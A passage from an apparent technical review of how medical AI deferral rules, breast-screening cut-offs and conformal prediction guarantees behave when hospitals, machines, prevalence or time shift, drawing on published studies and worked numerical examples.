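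However, a perfectly calibrated model can also have a large error on this measure. Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients, and a perfectly calibrated model gives those who have it an average risk of 20%. If the measure is calculated only for those patients, the observed frequency is 100% and the measured error is 0.80. The error is large for any rare condition that is hard to recognise, whether or not the model is calibrated.

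A calibrated model's AUROC can also be lower among the patients it does not defer than among all patients, even when every clearance follows from the hospital's costs. In the clearance example at 10% prevalence, the AUROC is 0.90 for all 10,000 patients but 0.63 for the 6,000 whom the model clears. The model defers the obvious cases to clinicians, and the 50 cases that remain look much like the healthy patients.

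Lechuga López and colleagues also gave rare conditions more weight during training. This raised MedFuse's average AUROC after deferral to 0.764, although the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. Overall calibration worsened, with the ordinary ECE rising from 0.02 to 0.05. Their results are good evidence that one confidence rule can work poorly across conditions, but weaker evidence that miscalibration is the reason. They trained and tested the models on patients from the same database, so they did not measure the effect of drift. To find out whether abstention harms patients, a hospital would have to count the missed cases for each condition, including those that clinicians miss after deferral.

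### Rules that take the clinician into account

Clinicians don't find every case. If they miss a share m of the cases they review, deferral costs R + p × m × M, and the threshold becomes

R / ((1 − m) × M)

If m is 20%, the 2% threshold rises to 2.5%, because each review prevents fewer missed cases. The right threshold can therefore differ between two hospitals even when the model is equally well calibrated at both.

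The best rule compares the clinician with the model on each case. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied a series of two models, but their result also applies when the second reader is a person. It is best to defer if

P(second reader is right) − P(first model is right) > cost of deferral

A confidence cut-off works just as well if the second reader is equally accurate on every case. It can fail if the second reader is a specialist who is good at only some cases. It also wastes the second reader's time on cases neither reader can judge, such as a badly blurred scan. It can also fail when the data shift, because the first model's confidence may no longer reflect its accuracy.

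In learned deferral, developers train a deferral rule instead of setting a cut-off on a finished model's confidence. If the training data include clinicians' answers, the rule can learn which cases they handle well. But the rule then depends on the accuracy of both the model and the clinicians, and either can drift.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned deferral rules with five uncertainty measures. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. At each deferral rate, they measured accuracy on the images left to the model, giving equal weight to glaucoma and healthy eyes. Accuracy should rise as more images go to a clinician, but with the learned rules it began to fall once deferral reached about 15% for one and 40% for the other. One rule had learned to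 defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur had little effect, but noise made most methods worse. With noise, only two uncertainty measures still identified the images the model was likely to misclassify. Both measure how much the answers vary across plausible versions of the network. One learned rule consistently deferred noisy images that the model would have classified correctly. None of the models classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so the researchers did not test deferral on those photographs.

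The study's results favour uncertainty measures, but they don't show that a fixed threshold keeps working when the data shift. The researchers varied the threshold on each set of altered images to cover many deferral rates, so they tested whether the most uncertain predictions were the wrong ones. A threshold chosen beforehand could still have deferred far too many images or too few. Small changes in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump to 100%. The learned rules also used a fixed penalty for deferral and no data on clinicians' accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about rules that model the clinician.

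A clinician's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly judged healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, or 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

Mou and colleagues replace the clinician's fixed accuracy in the deferral rule with an estimate based on whether the clinician's recent answers were correct. Their system defers less when accuracy falls, and it outperformed standard learned deferral on chest X-rays and two non-medical tasks. But the clinicians were simulated, and a hospital often learns only weeks later whether a diagnosis was right. Mou and colleagues also assume that the relationship between images and diagnoses stays the same, so their method addresses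 drift in the clinician but not in the model.

Expert availability matters too, because someone has to review each deferred case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the accuracy and availability of experts change over time, but its experiments do not involve patients.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) adapts the deferral rule to a new hospital without changing the model, for treatments with several steps. This could help where regulation makes the model hard to modify. The method uses the hospital's past records to estimate how patients' conditions change under treatment, and defers when waiting one more step would probably lead to a worse outcome. The paper reports a better balance between outcomes and the number of deferrals in simulated and real data. The method needs local records,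 which can become outdated as treatment changes.

### How clinicians respond to an abstention

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a random half saw every AI prediction. When the prediction was wrong, and in a few cases when it was right, the other half instead saw a message that the model deferred to them.

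| Decisions where the AI was wrong or abstained | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the additional unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as they did after a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions.

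Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The study also used written cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such a tool was older and included more physicians.

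An effect of this size could change the best response to drift. In the clearance example at 20% prevalence, lowering the cut-off to 0.9% adds 1,811 reviews of patients, 60 of whom have the disease. The change is worthwhile if clinicians miss 31% of cases, because the 41 or so they find are worth 2,070 reviews, but not if they miss 42%, because the 35 or so they find are worth only 1,740. Clinicians already review another 1,900 patients with the disease. If the same rates applied to all of them, clinicians would find about 209 more cases by missing 31% instead of 42%, several times as many as they would find because of the lower cut-off.

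## What happened when breast-screening AI met new machines and a later year?

In late 2023, two London breast-screening services tested an AI system whose cut-off had been set on mammograms taken about eight years earlier. It flagged far more women than intended, although it ranked them as well as before. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe both the original evaluation and the London test in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Several of these researchers work for Google, which developed the system.

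The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In some services, a panel then arbitrates only the cases on which the readers disagree. In others, it reviews every case that either reader wants to recall. Google designed its system to replace the second reader. The system scores each case from four images and recommends recall if the score reaches the cut-off.

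### A cut-off based on old images

Kelly and colleagues first tested the system on 115,973 women from five services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that no reader had noticed at the time. The AI found 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

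The researchers gave each service its own cut-off. They used a separate set of that service's older images to find the one that detected the most cancers with a tolerable number of recalls, and they left the model unchanged.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the system at 12 screening sites in two of the five services. Staff did not act on its output, so it did not affect any woman's care. After about two weeks, the researchers reviewed the recall rates and raised the cut-off.

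| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened at the first cut-off | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Women screened at the second cut-off | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At the first cut-off, the AI would have recalled about 440 women, while the first readers recalled about 175. Prevalence shift can't explain the increase in recalls, because screening found cancer in 0.71% of women at service 1 and 0.83% at service 2, almost the same as in the older data (0.73% and 0.84%).

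Some of the additional women may have had cancers that the human readers missed. The London data can't show whether they did, because the researchers followed every woman for only three months and the AI's recommendations did not lead to further tests. But in the older data, only about 1% of women had a cancer that emerged after the first screening. Even if the AI had found every such cancer, that would explain about one percentage point of a gap of seven or more, so most of the additional recalls were almost certainly false alarms.

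When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, the AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the older and the newer data. The new images may have raised most scores without changing their order, so more women crossed the fixed cut-off. Kelly and colleagues note that the score was not a well-calibrated probability of cancer to begin with. The London test therefore measured a change in the operating point, not in the calibration slope or O:E.

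### Why the researchers used recall rates

The London test included 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in 73 of them, or about nine a week across both services. If a model predicted nine cancers in a week and nine occurred, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected cancers (O:E) would run from about 0.5 to 1.9. Even with all 73 cancers, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.3. Results of further tests also arrive weeks after the mammogram, and cancers that screening misses may not appear for years.

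Recall rates are available much sooner. The AI typically finished reading a case within 18 minutes of the mammogram, and the first human reader finished about two days later. With more than 1,100 women screened a week, a doubling of the recall rate is obvious within days.

Kelly and colleagues set two limits for the new cut-off. The AI's recall rate could be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. They then used the images collected in London to adjust the cut-off.

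At service 1, the AI's new recall rate was exactly two percentage points above the first reader's. But the first reader's rate had risen from 3.8% to 4.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The AI's new rate was 2.9 points above the earlier human rate, which would have exceeded the two-point limit. A limit set relative to human readers can therefore shift even if the AI stays the same.

Service 2 missed the target by more than three points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this if the researchers chose a cut-off that met the target on the first two weeks' images. The women or machines may have differed in later weeks. Kelly and colleagues report that the women screened varied widely from week to week. A cut-off chosen this way can therefore miss the target by the following month.

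### What a recall rate can miss

The recall rate combines correct recalls and false alarms. If π is the share of women with cancer, then

recall rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

If 0.8% of screened women have cancer and the AI detects 90% of them, they contribute only 0.72 percentage points to the recall rate. If sensitivity fell to 45%, the AI would miss half the cancers it used to find, but the recall rate would fall by only 0.36 points. Weekly recall rates in London could vary by more than a point in either direction by chance alone. The recall rate is therefore a poor way to detect missed cancers, though it is a good way to detect a surge in false alarms.

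The human recall rate helps to interpret a change in the AI's rate. If women started arriving with more suspicious lumps, both rates should rise. In London, the AI's rate was about twice its rate in the older data, but the readers' rate had not doubled, which suggests a problem with the AI or its images. But human readers also change, and Kelly and colleagues found that they had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

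Radiologists and AI can also react differently to the same change in the images. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with a combination of AI models on 28,278 mammograms. Each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure lowered the AI's specificity by 4.5 percentage points, with no clear effect on the radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points, with no clear effect on the AI. A steady recall rate among radiologists therefore doesn't show that the images are unchanged.

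There is also no single correct recall rate. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to the cut-off and how disagreements are handled, not to the algorithm. In the older NHS data, the AI recalled more women than the first reader but found more cancers. A rule that keeps the AI's recall close to the human rate may miss some of those extra cancers.

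### New machines and new software

In the older NHS data, the AI's recall rate was already higher on a newer machine. The AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the Lorad Selenia, a mammography machine made by Hologic, and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The Dimensions accounted for only 4,692 of the 82,532 cases from the two machines, so it had little effect on the overall recall rate.

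If a service replaced all its older machines, a rise from 6.3% to 10.9% would account for most of the change in London. Kelly and colleagues list the new machine, the change in human readers and differences in case mix as probable causes, but they did not test each one separately. The machines in the older data may also have been used to screen different groups of women, so the equipment may not explain the whole 4.6-point difference.

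In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared three manufacturers' machines within one Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from 2022 and 2023. They first chose one cut-off score for all machines, then one for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
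|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at the shared cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screening cancers flagged | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Machine's own cut-off | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own cut-off | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screening cancers flagged | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

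At the shared cut-off, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers in mammograms from the Philips machine. A manager who looked only at the share of women flagged might have thought the AI worked best on that machine. Comparing the AI with human readers would have hinted at the problem, because at least one reader found something abnormal in 8.2% of Philips mammograms, a higher share than on either of the other machines.

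Separate cut-offs reduced the total number of flagged mammograms by almost a third and found two more of the screening cancers. But the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. When a model ranks patients poorly, moving the cut-off can catch the remaining cancers only by flagging many more healthy women. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI's training data included too few Philips images, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines.

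The exact cut-offs are uncertain because Blum and colleagues had only 21 cancers on the GE machine and 35 on the Philips, including cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram. They chose the cut-offs with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which in these data treats one missed cancer as equal to about 173 false alarms. They also tested the cut-offs on the same women they used to choose them, which tends to overstate how well the cut-offs would work for new patients.

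The same cut-off can give different sensitivity on different manufacturers' machines, even when the AUROC is similar. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, sensitivity at the same cut-off was 90.1% on one manufacturer's machines and 81.8% on another's, while the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.92 respectively.

Upgrading a mammography machine's software can affect an AI as much as a new machine does. In a screening programme in north-east Scotland, another commercial AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the machines, although the AI had not changed and the first reader's recall rate stayed about the same. The AI needed different cut-offs for images from the old and new software. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found several software versions in use at the same time on Hologic machines, so even two machines of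 the same model may need different cut-offs.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues developed a way to adjust for such changes without waiting for diagnoses (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, 2023). Some of them worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops breast-screening AI. Their method maps scores from a new machine onto the distribution of scores from the old one. A score at the 95th percentile on the new machine becomes the 95th-percentile score on the old, so the original cut-off flags about the same share of women as before. About 250 cases from the new machine were enough to largely restore the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

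The method also worked when the researchers simulated a software update that sharpened the images. But it assumes that the women screened have not changed. If cancer became more common, the method would treat the rise in scores as a fault in the images and remove it, and the AI would miss some of the additional cases.

### Ten thousand local cases

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Google system with human arbitration. Google had used 10,000 past cases from each of two London centres to choose a cut-off suited to local recall rates, and said it would do the same at any NHS centre before clinical use. Warren and colleagues excluded those women and tested the system on others, most of them screened in 2016.

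A sample of ten thousand cases is large enough to estimate a recall rate of 6.5% to within about half a percentage point. It would contain only about 75 cancers found at screening, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by seven points in either direction. The sample is therefore much better for controlling workload than for checking how many cancers the AI finds.

The age of the images matters as well as their number. The London services already had local cut-offs in 2023, but these were based on older images. A service with a new machine starts with no images from it. At the pace of the London test, service 1 would need roughly six months to collect 10,000.

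An arbitration panel can catch many false alarms, but this takes time. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. Replacing the second reader with AI raised the arbitration rate from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.9% with AI and 4.2% without it. If a drifted cut-off doubled the AI's recall rate, much of the extra work would fall on the panel.

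More false alarms could also make readers less willing to trust a correct alarm. The panels rejected 93 correct AI recommendations to recall, although in many of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place or added false marks elsewhere. Warren and colleagues suggest that fewer false marks might help readers recognise the real cancers, but they did not test whether a higher cut-off would have this effect.

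### Calibration by ethnicity and age

Kelly and colleagues also compared calibration between groups in the older data. They found no concerning differences within the range of cut-offs they used. The AI flagged Asian women and women aged 50 to 59 somewhat too readily compared with other groups, most clearly at higher cut-offs, outside that range.

The researchers raised the cut-off in London, which could bring it closer to the range where those differences were clearest. The new machines had probably changed the scores, so the earlier comparison may not apply to the new cut-off, and the London test was too small to repeat that comparison. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of sensitivity needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Reaching 10,000 examinations of Asian women would take almost 54,000 screens in total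 at the centre in Warren and colleagues' study where 18.6% of the women were Asian.

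## Do conformal prediction guarantees hold at a new hospital or a later date?

A fixed threshold fails under drift because the same score then corresponds to a different risk. Conformal prediction works even when scores are not correct probabilities. It uses a sample of patients with known outcomes, the calibration patients, to turn any model's predictions into sets of possible answers that contain the true answer with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%. The share of sets that contain the true answer is called the coverage. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration patients and the new patient carries no information, as when all of them come from one population. This assumption can fail at another hospital or at a later date.

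### From 99 patients to a cut-off

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage for a yes-or-no diagnosis. It has 99 patients with known diagnoses whose data played no part in training the model. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, then takes three steps:

1. Give each of the 99 patients a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A patient with the disease and a predicted risk of 80% has a score of 0.2, while a healthy patient with the same prediction has a score of 0.8.
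2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For n patients and a permitted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each answer would have if it were true. Every answer with a score at or below the cut-off goes into the set.

With a cut-off of 0.70, three new patients would get these sets:

| Predicted risk | Score of "disease" | Score of "no disease" | Set |
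|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | No disease |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | Both: defer to a clinician |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.85 | Disease |

At this cut-off, every patient with a predicted risk between 30% and 70% gets both answers and goes to a clinician. If the cut-off is below 0.5, no set can contain both answers. At 0.40, patients with predicted risks between 40% and 60% get an empty set, so the hospital needs a rule for them too.

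The proof is short. The new patient's true answer is in the set if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Leaving ties aside, this happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of all 100. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so

P(the set contains the truth) = P(rank ≤ 90) = 90/100

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gets a higher cut-off, so more of its sets contain both answers.

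The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. Even if nothing has changed, a hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points with 99 calibration patients and about one point with 1,000.

### Where the proof fails

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that a new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If the model makes larger errors at a new hospital, scores there tend to rank near the top. Coverage is then whatever share of the new patients scores at or below the old cut-off.

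Prevalence shift can break the guarantee even though sick patients look as before and so do healthy ones. Let C₁ be the coverage among patients with the disease, C₀ the coverage among those without it, and π the prevalence. Then

coverage = (1 − π) × C₀ + π × C₁

Suppose that C₀ is 97%, C₁ is 27% and 10% of patients have the disease. Overall coverage is then 90%, as guaranteed. If prevalence doubles to 20%, C₀ and C₁ stay the same but overall coverage falls to 83%.

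Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) showed both kinds of failure in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They trained networks to find tumour tissue in slides from three clinics and set the cut-off using 1,000 small image patches. Coverage matched the target on held-out images from the same clinics but fell short at two other clinics. It also fell short on images from the original clinics after the researchers resampled them to change how common tumour was. In a second experiment with seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for harmless moles and too low for melanoma.

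A new cut-off based on 1,000 patches from the two other clinics restored coverage. This was a favourable test, because the dataset came from 50 slides, so many of the patches used to set the new cut-off probably shared a slide with those used to check it. A similar recalibration worked for images of white blood cells in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. With 1,000 calibration images from an external dataset, coverage on another 1,000 images was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%.

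### A kidney-disease stress test

The largest shortfall in coverage comes from a small study of chronic kidney disease. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and used another 60 to set conformal cut-offs with a target coverage of 0.90. Coverage ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 on 61 further patients from the same dataset, but only from 0.21 to 0.25 on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

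Chance can't explain a fall of that size. Even the best result in Boston, 24 of 97 patients, has a 95% interval of only about 17% to 34%. But several things changed between the two datasets:

- In Vellore, 62.5% of the patients had kidney disease, compared with 23 of the 97 in Boston (23.7%).
- The Vellore data came with a recorded diagnosis. In Boston, Eniolade counted patients as cases if their estimated kidney filtration rate was below 60 at their first admission. Clinicians diagnose chronic disease only when an abnormality lasts at least three months, so some of the Boston cases may have had a temporary injury.
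- Seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the Boston data. Eniolade filled them with typical Vellore values, which were the same for every Boston patient.

The difference in prevalence can't be the main cause of the lost coverage, though Eniolade names it as the most direct cause of the calibration error in Boston. For two of the models, the prediction sets excluded the correct label for only 2 of the 61 test patients in Vellore. Even if both patients were healthy, a change in prevalence alone would have left coverage at about 93%. It would also have left the AUROC unchanged, but the AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the level of random ranking.

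The logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single answer, and its coverage was 0.237, or 23 out of 97, which is the result of telling everyone that they have kidney disease. Differences between the patients can cause this, but so can the way someone matched the two datasets.

The study shows that a conformal guarantee can fail completely and that the failure may not be visible in the prediction sets, since four of the five models still returned a single answer for at least 80% of patients. It does not estimate how much coverage a model loses at a typical new hospital. The Boston data are a public demonstration sample meant for testing software, and Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test rather than a validation.

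### Larger tests in sepsis

A much larger study found that the guarantee weakened only slightly at other hospitals. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at one Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis would die, then tested it on 10,362 patients from eICU, a database of many US hospitals. The permitted error rate was 10%. Errors rose from 10.5% of patients in Boston to 11.8% in eICU, and the share of patients flagged for a clinician rose from 29.4% to 38.6%.

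Two features of the study made this result more likely. Mortality was almost the same in both datasets (16.5% and 17.0%), and Yang and colleagues set separate cut-offs for patients who died and patients who survived, which protects against a change in mortality anyway. The model still ranked patients fairly well, though its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.80.

The 11.8% is a share of all patients, including those the model deferred. Among the 6,358 eICU patients it did not defer, about 19% got a wrong answer, up from 15% in Boston. Conformal prediction does not guarantee accuracy within this group, which is why Mehrtens and colleagues warn against using single-answer sets to select accurate predictions.

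A conformal guarantee can hold despite a detectable shift in the data. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a statistical test confirmed that 789 external lymphoma samples differed from the original data, but the conformal model misclassified 26 of them (3.3%), within its 5% error limit.

The choice of inputs can affect coverage as much as the hospital does. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted sepsis deaths from gene activity in the blood of 936 patients in four cohorts, holding out each cohort in turn. A logistic regression on 7,660 genes averaged 56% coverage against a target of 90%. When they condensed the genes into 50 biological pathways, coverage was 91%. Cut-offs based on patients from the held-out cohort brought both versions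 close to the target, so the difference between cohorts had caused the loss of coverage. But neither version was useful, with AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.56.

### Separate cut-offs in 82 hospitals

A hospital could try to protect coverage by setting separate cut-offs for different kinds of patients. In September 2026, You, Ou and colleagues tested this idea in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using data on 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units of one Boston hospital. Their models predicted death in hospital from data recorded on the first day of intensive care.

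They divided patients by whether the record contained a particular measurement, such as urine output. Hospitals differ in what they measure, and patients who lack a measurement may differ from those who have it. The researchers chose the measurement whose availability varied most between sites, using hospitals not used for training, calibration or testing. They then set a separate cut-off for each group. For each method, they calculated the coverage gap, which is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage.

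Separate cut-offs reduced the average gap on pooled test patients by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, across all three model types and both datasets. Most of that gain disappeared within individual eICU hospitals. The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, when separate cut-offs replace a single one. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | All patients pooled | Same hospital weights for both groups | Each hospital's own gap, averaged |
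|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.08 | −1.78 | −0.72 |
| Boosted trees | −0.52 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Neural network | −1.24 | −0.77 | −0.07 |

The change from the first column to the second shows the effect of weighting. Suppose hospitals X and Y each have 1,000 patients, and urine output is missing for 800 at X and 200 at Y. In this example, the separate cut-off for patients without the measurement is higher than the shared one, so it raises coverage at both hospitals.

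| Patients without the measurement | Hospital X (800) | Hospital Y (200) | Pooled | Average of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with one shared cut-off | 86% | 92% | 87.2% | 89% |
| Coverage with a separate cut-off | 90% | 98% | 91.6% | 94% |

With the new cut-off, the gap between pooled coverage and 90% shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.6. If the two hospitals are weighted equally, the gap grows from 1 point to 4. The pooled figure improves because four fifths of these patients are at hospital X, where the new cut-off happens to give about 90% coverage.

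The difference between the second and third columns comes mostly from errors cancelling out, which can also hide errors in different patient groups. You et al. construct an example with two equally large hospitals. At the first, coverage is 80% for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without it. At the second, these figures are reversed. Each group's coverage is 90% across the two hospitals combined, but at each hospital it is ten points above or below that.

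Weighting explains the reversal in the boosted trees, and cancellation explains most of the lost gain in the other two models. The reversal is weak evidence of harm, because separate cut-offs changed the prediction sets of only about 1% of patients in the boosted trees, and none of the within-hospital differences was distinguishable from zero after adjustment for multiple comparisons. But the result shows that a better pooled figure is not evidence of better coverage at any particular hospital.

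In the same study, boosted trees with separate cut-offs had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but their prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so predicting survival for every patient would still give coverage of about 90%. In general, 90% overall coverage guarantees a coverage of only 1 − 0.1/π among patients with an outcome of frequency π. For patients who die, that is 50% if a fifth of all patients die and 0% if a tenth die.

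Calibration affects which patients are covered, although the overall guarantee does not depend on it. You and colleagues multiplied all predicted odds of death by 4 and set new cut-offs. The patients' ranking and the overall coverage hardly changed, but coverage among those who died rose to 59.3%. When the odds were divided by 4 instead, it fell to 2.4%. Higher predictions lower the scores of patients who die and raise the scores of those who survive, so more of the patients who die and fewer of the survivors fall below the cut-off. A drift in baseline risk could have the same effect, and a hospital that checks only overall coverage would not notice.

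### Reweighting the calibration patients

Under covariate shift, a hospital can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble its new ones. Let w(x) be how common patients with features x are at the new hospital, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the share of the total weight that each calibration patient receives:

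pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

The last term belongs to the new patient, whose true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinitely high. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the total shares of the calibration patients at or below it reach 90%.

Suppose that 66 of the 99 calibration patients are under 70 and 33 are older, while two thirds of the patients at the new hospital are over 70. The weights are 0.5 for younger patients and 2 for older ones, so each older patient counts four times as much as a younger one. If a new patient is so unusual that their own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the calibration patients' weights add up to less than 90%. The cut-off then becomes infinite, so the set contains both answers and a clinician decides.

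*KMM-CP* (2026) states the two assumptions behind the guarantee. Patients with the same features must have the same risk at both hospitals, and the calibration data must include every kind of patient found at the new one. The first assumption fails under concept shift. For example, heart surgery became safer for patients with the same risk factors, so no weighting of the earlier patients by those factors could have reproduced the new death rate.

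Hospitals also have to estimate the weights. Lambert et al. (2024, *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*) predicted a range for an object's volume in a synthetic image task. Under a shift, coverage fell to 87.5%, below the 95% target. Two versions of the weighting raised coverage to 95.2% and 93.4%, but widened the average range from 95 mm³ to 153 and 129 mm³, respectively. They warn that the weights can grow without limit if the shift is too large.

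Clinical results have been less encouraging. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied conformal prediction to pancreatic cancers from another cohort. Coverage was 84.7% with or without weighting, against a target of 95%. You et al. tried a simple version of weighting that corrected only for how often the chosen measurement was missing. It left the coverage gap in eICU unchanged and reduced it by about one percentage point between the Boston care units.

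### Correcting for prevalence

For prevalence shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis, not the features. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives them from the same kind of ratio. If prevalence changes from r to s, a calibration patient with the disease gets a weight of s/r and one without it gets (1 − s)/(1 − r). The odds correction for predicted risks uses the same two factors, and both methods require an estimate of the new prevalence.

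A hospital can avoid that estimate by using separate cut-offs for sick and healthy calibration patients. It compares the answer "disease" with the cut-off from sick patients and "no disease" with the cut-off from healthy ones, as Yang and colleagues did. Coverage is then 90% in each class at any prevalence, if patients within each class look as they did before. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration patients in each class. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of patients, so the answer for that class goes into every set.

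### How much coverage can a shift remove?

Separate cut-offs for groups of patients, which researchers call Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantee coverage in each group only if the patients within it are exchangeable. You and colleagues derive a bound for the case where they are not. Let δ be the largest difference, at any possible cut-off, between the shares of old and new patients in the group who score at or below it. Leaving ties aside, a group with n calibration patients has an expected coverage that satisfies

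|coverage − 90%| ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1)

A shared cut-off adds a term to the right side for the difference between the group's scores and everyone else's. Separate cut-offs remove that term but don't reduce δ, the change between hospitals. The last term is also larger for small groups.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a bound for a variant that scores each case before the model learns from it:

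coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − 2 × (average distance between past cases and the new one)

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. In the earlier example, where prevalence rose from 10% to 20%, it is 0.10, so the bound guarantees only 60% coverage. The bound by You and colleagues, which applies to ordinary split conformal prediction, guarantees 80% in that example with a large calibration sample. The actual coverage was 83%. A hospital still needs local outcomes with either bound, because it can't calculate the scores of the true answers without knowing those answers.

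### Adjusting the error rate over time

For drift over time, a hospital can adjust the permitted error rate after every case. The usual rule, which *OmniST* (2026) takes from work by Gibbs and Candès, is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

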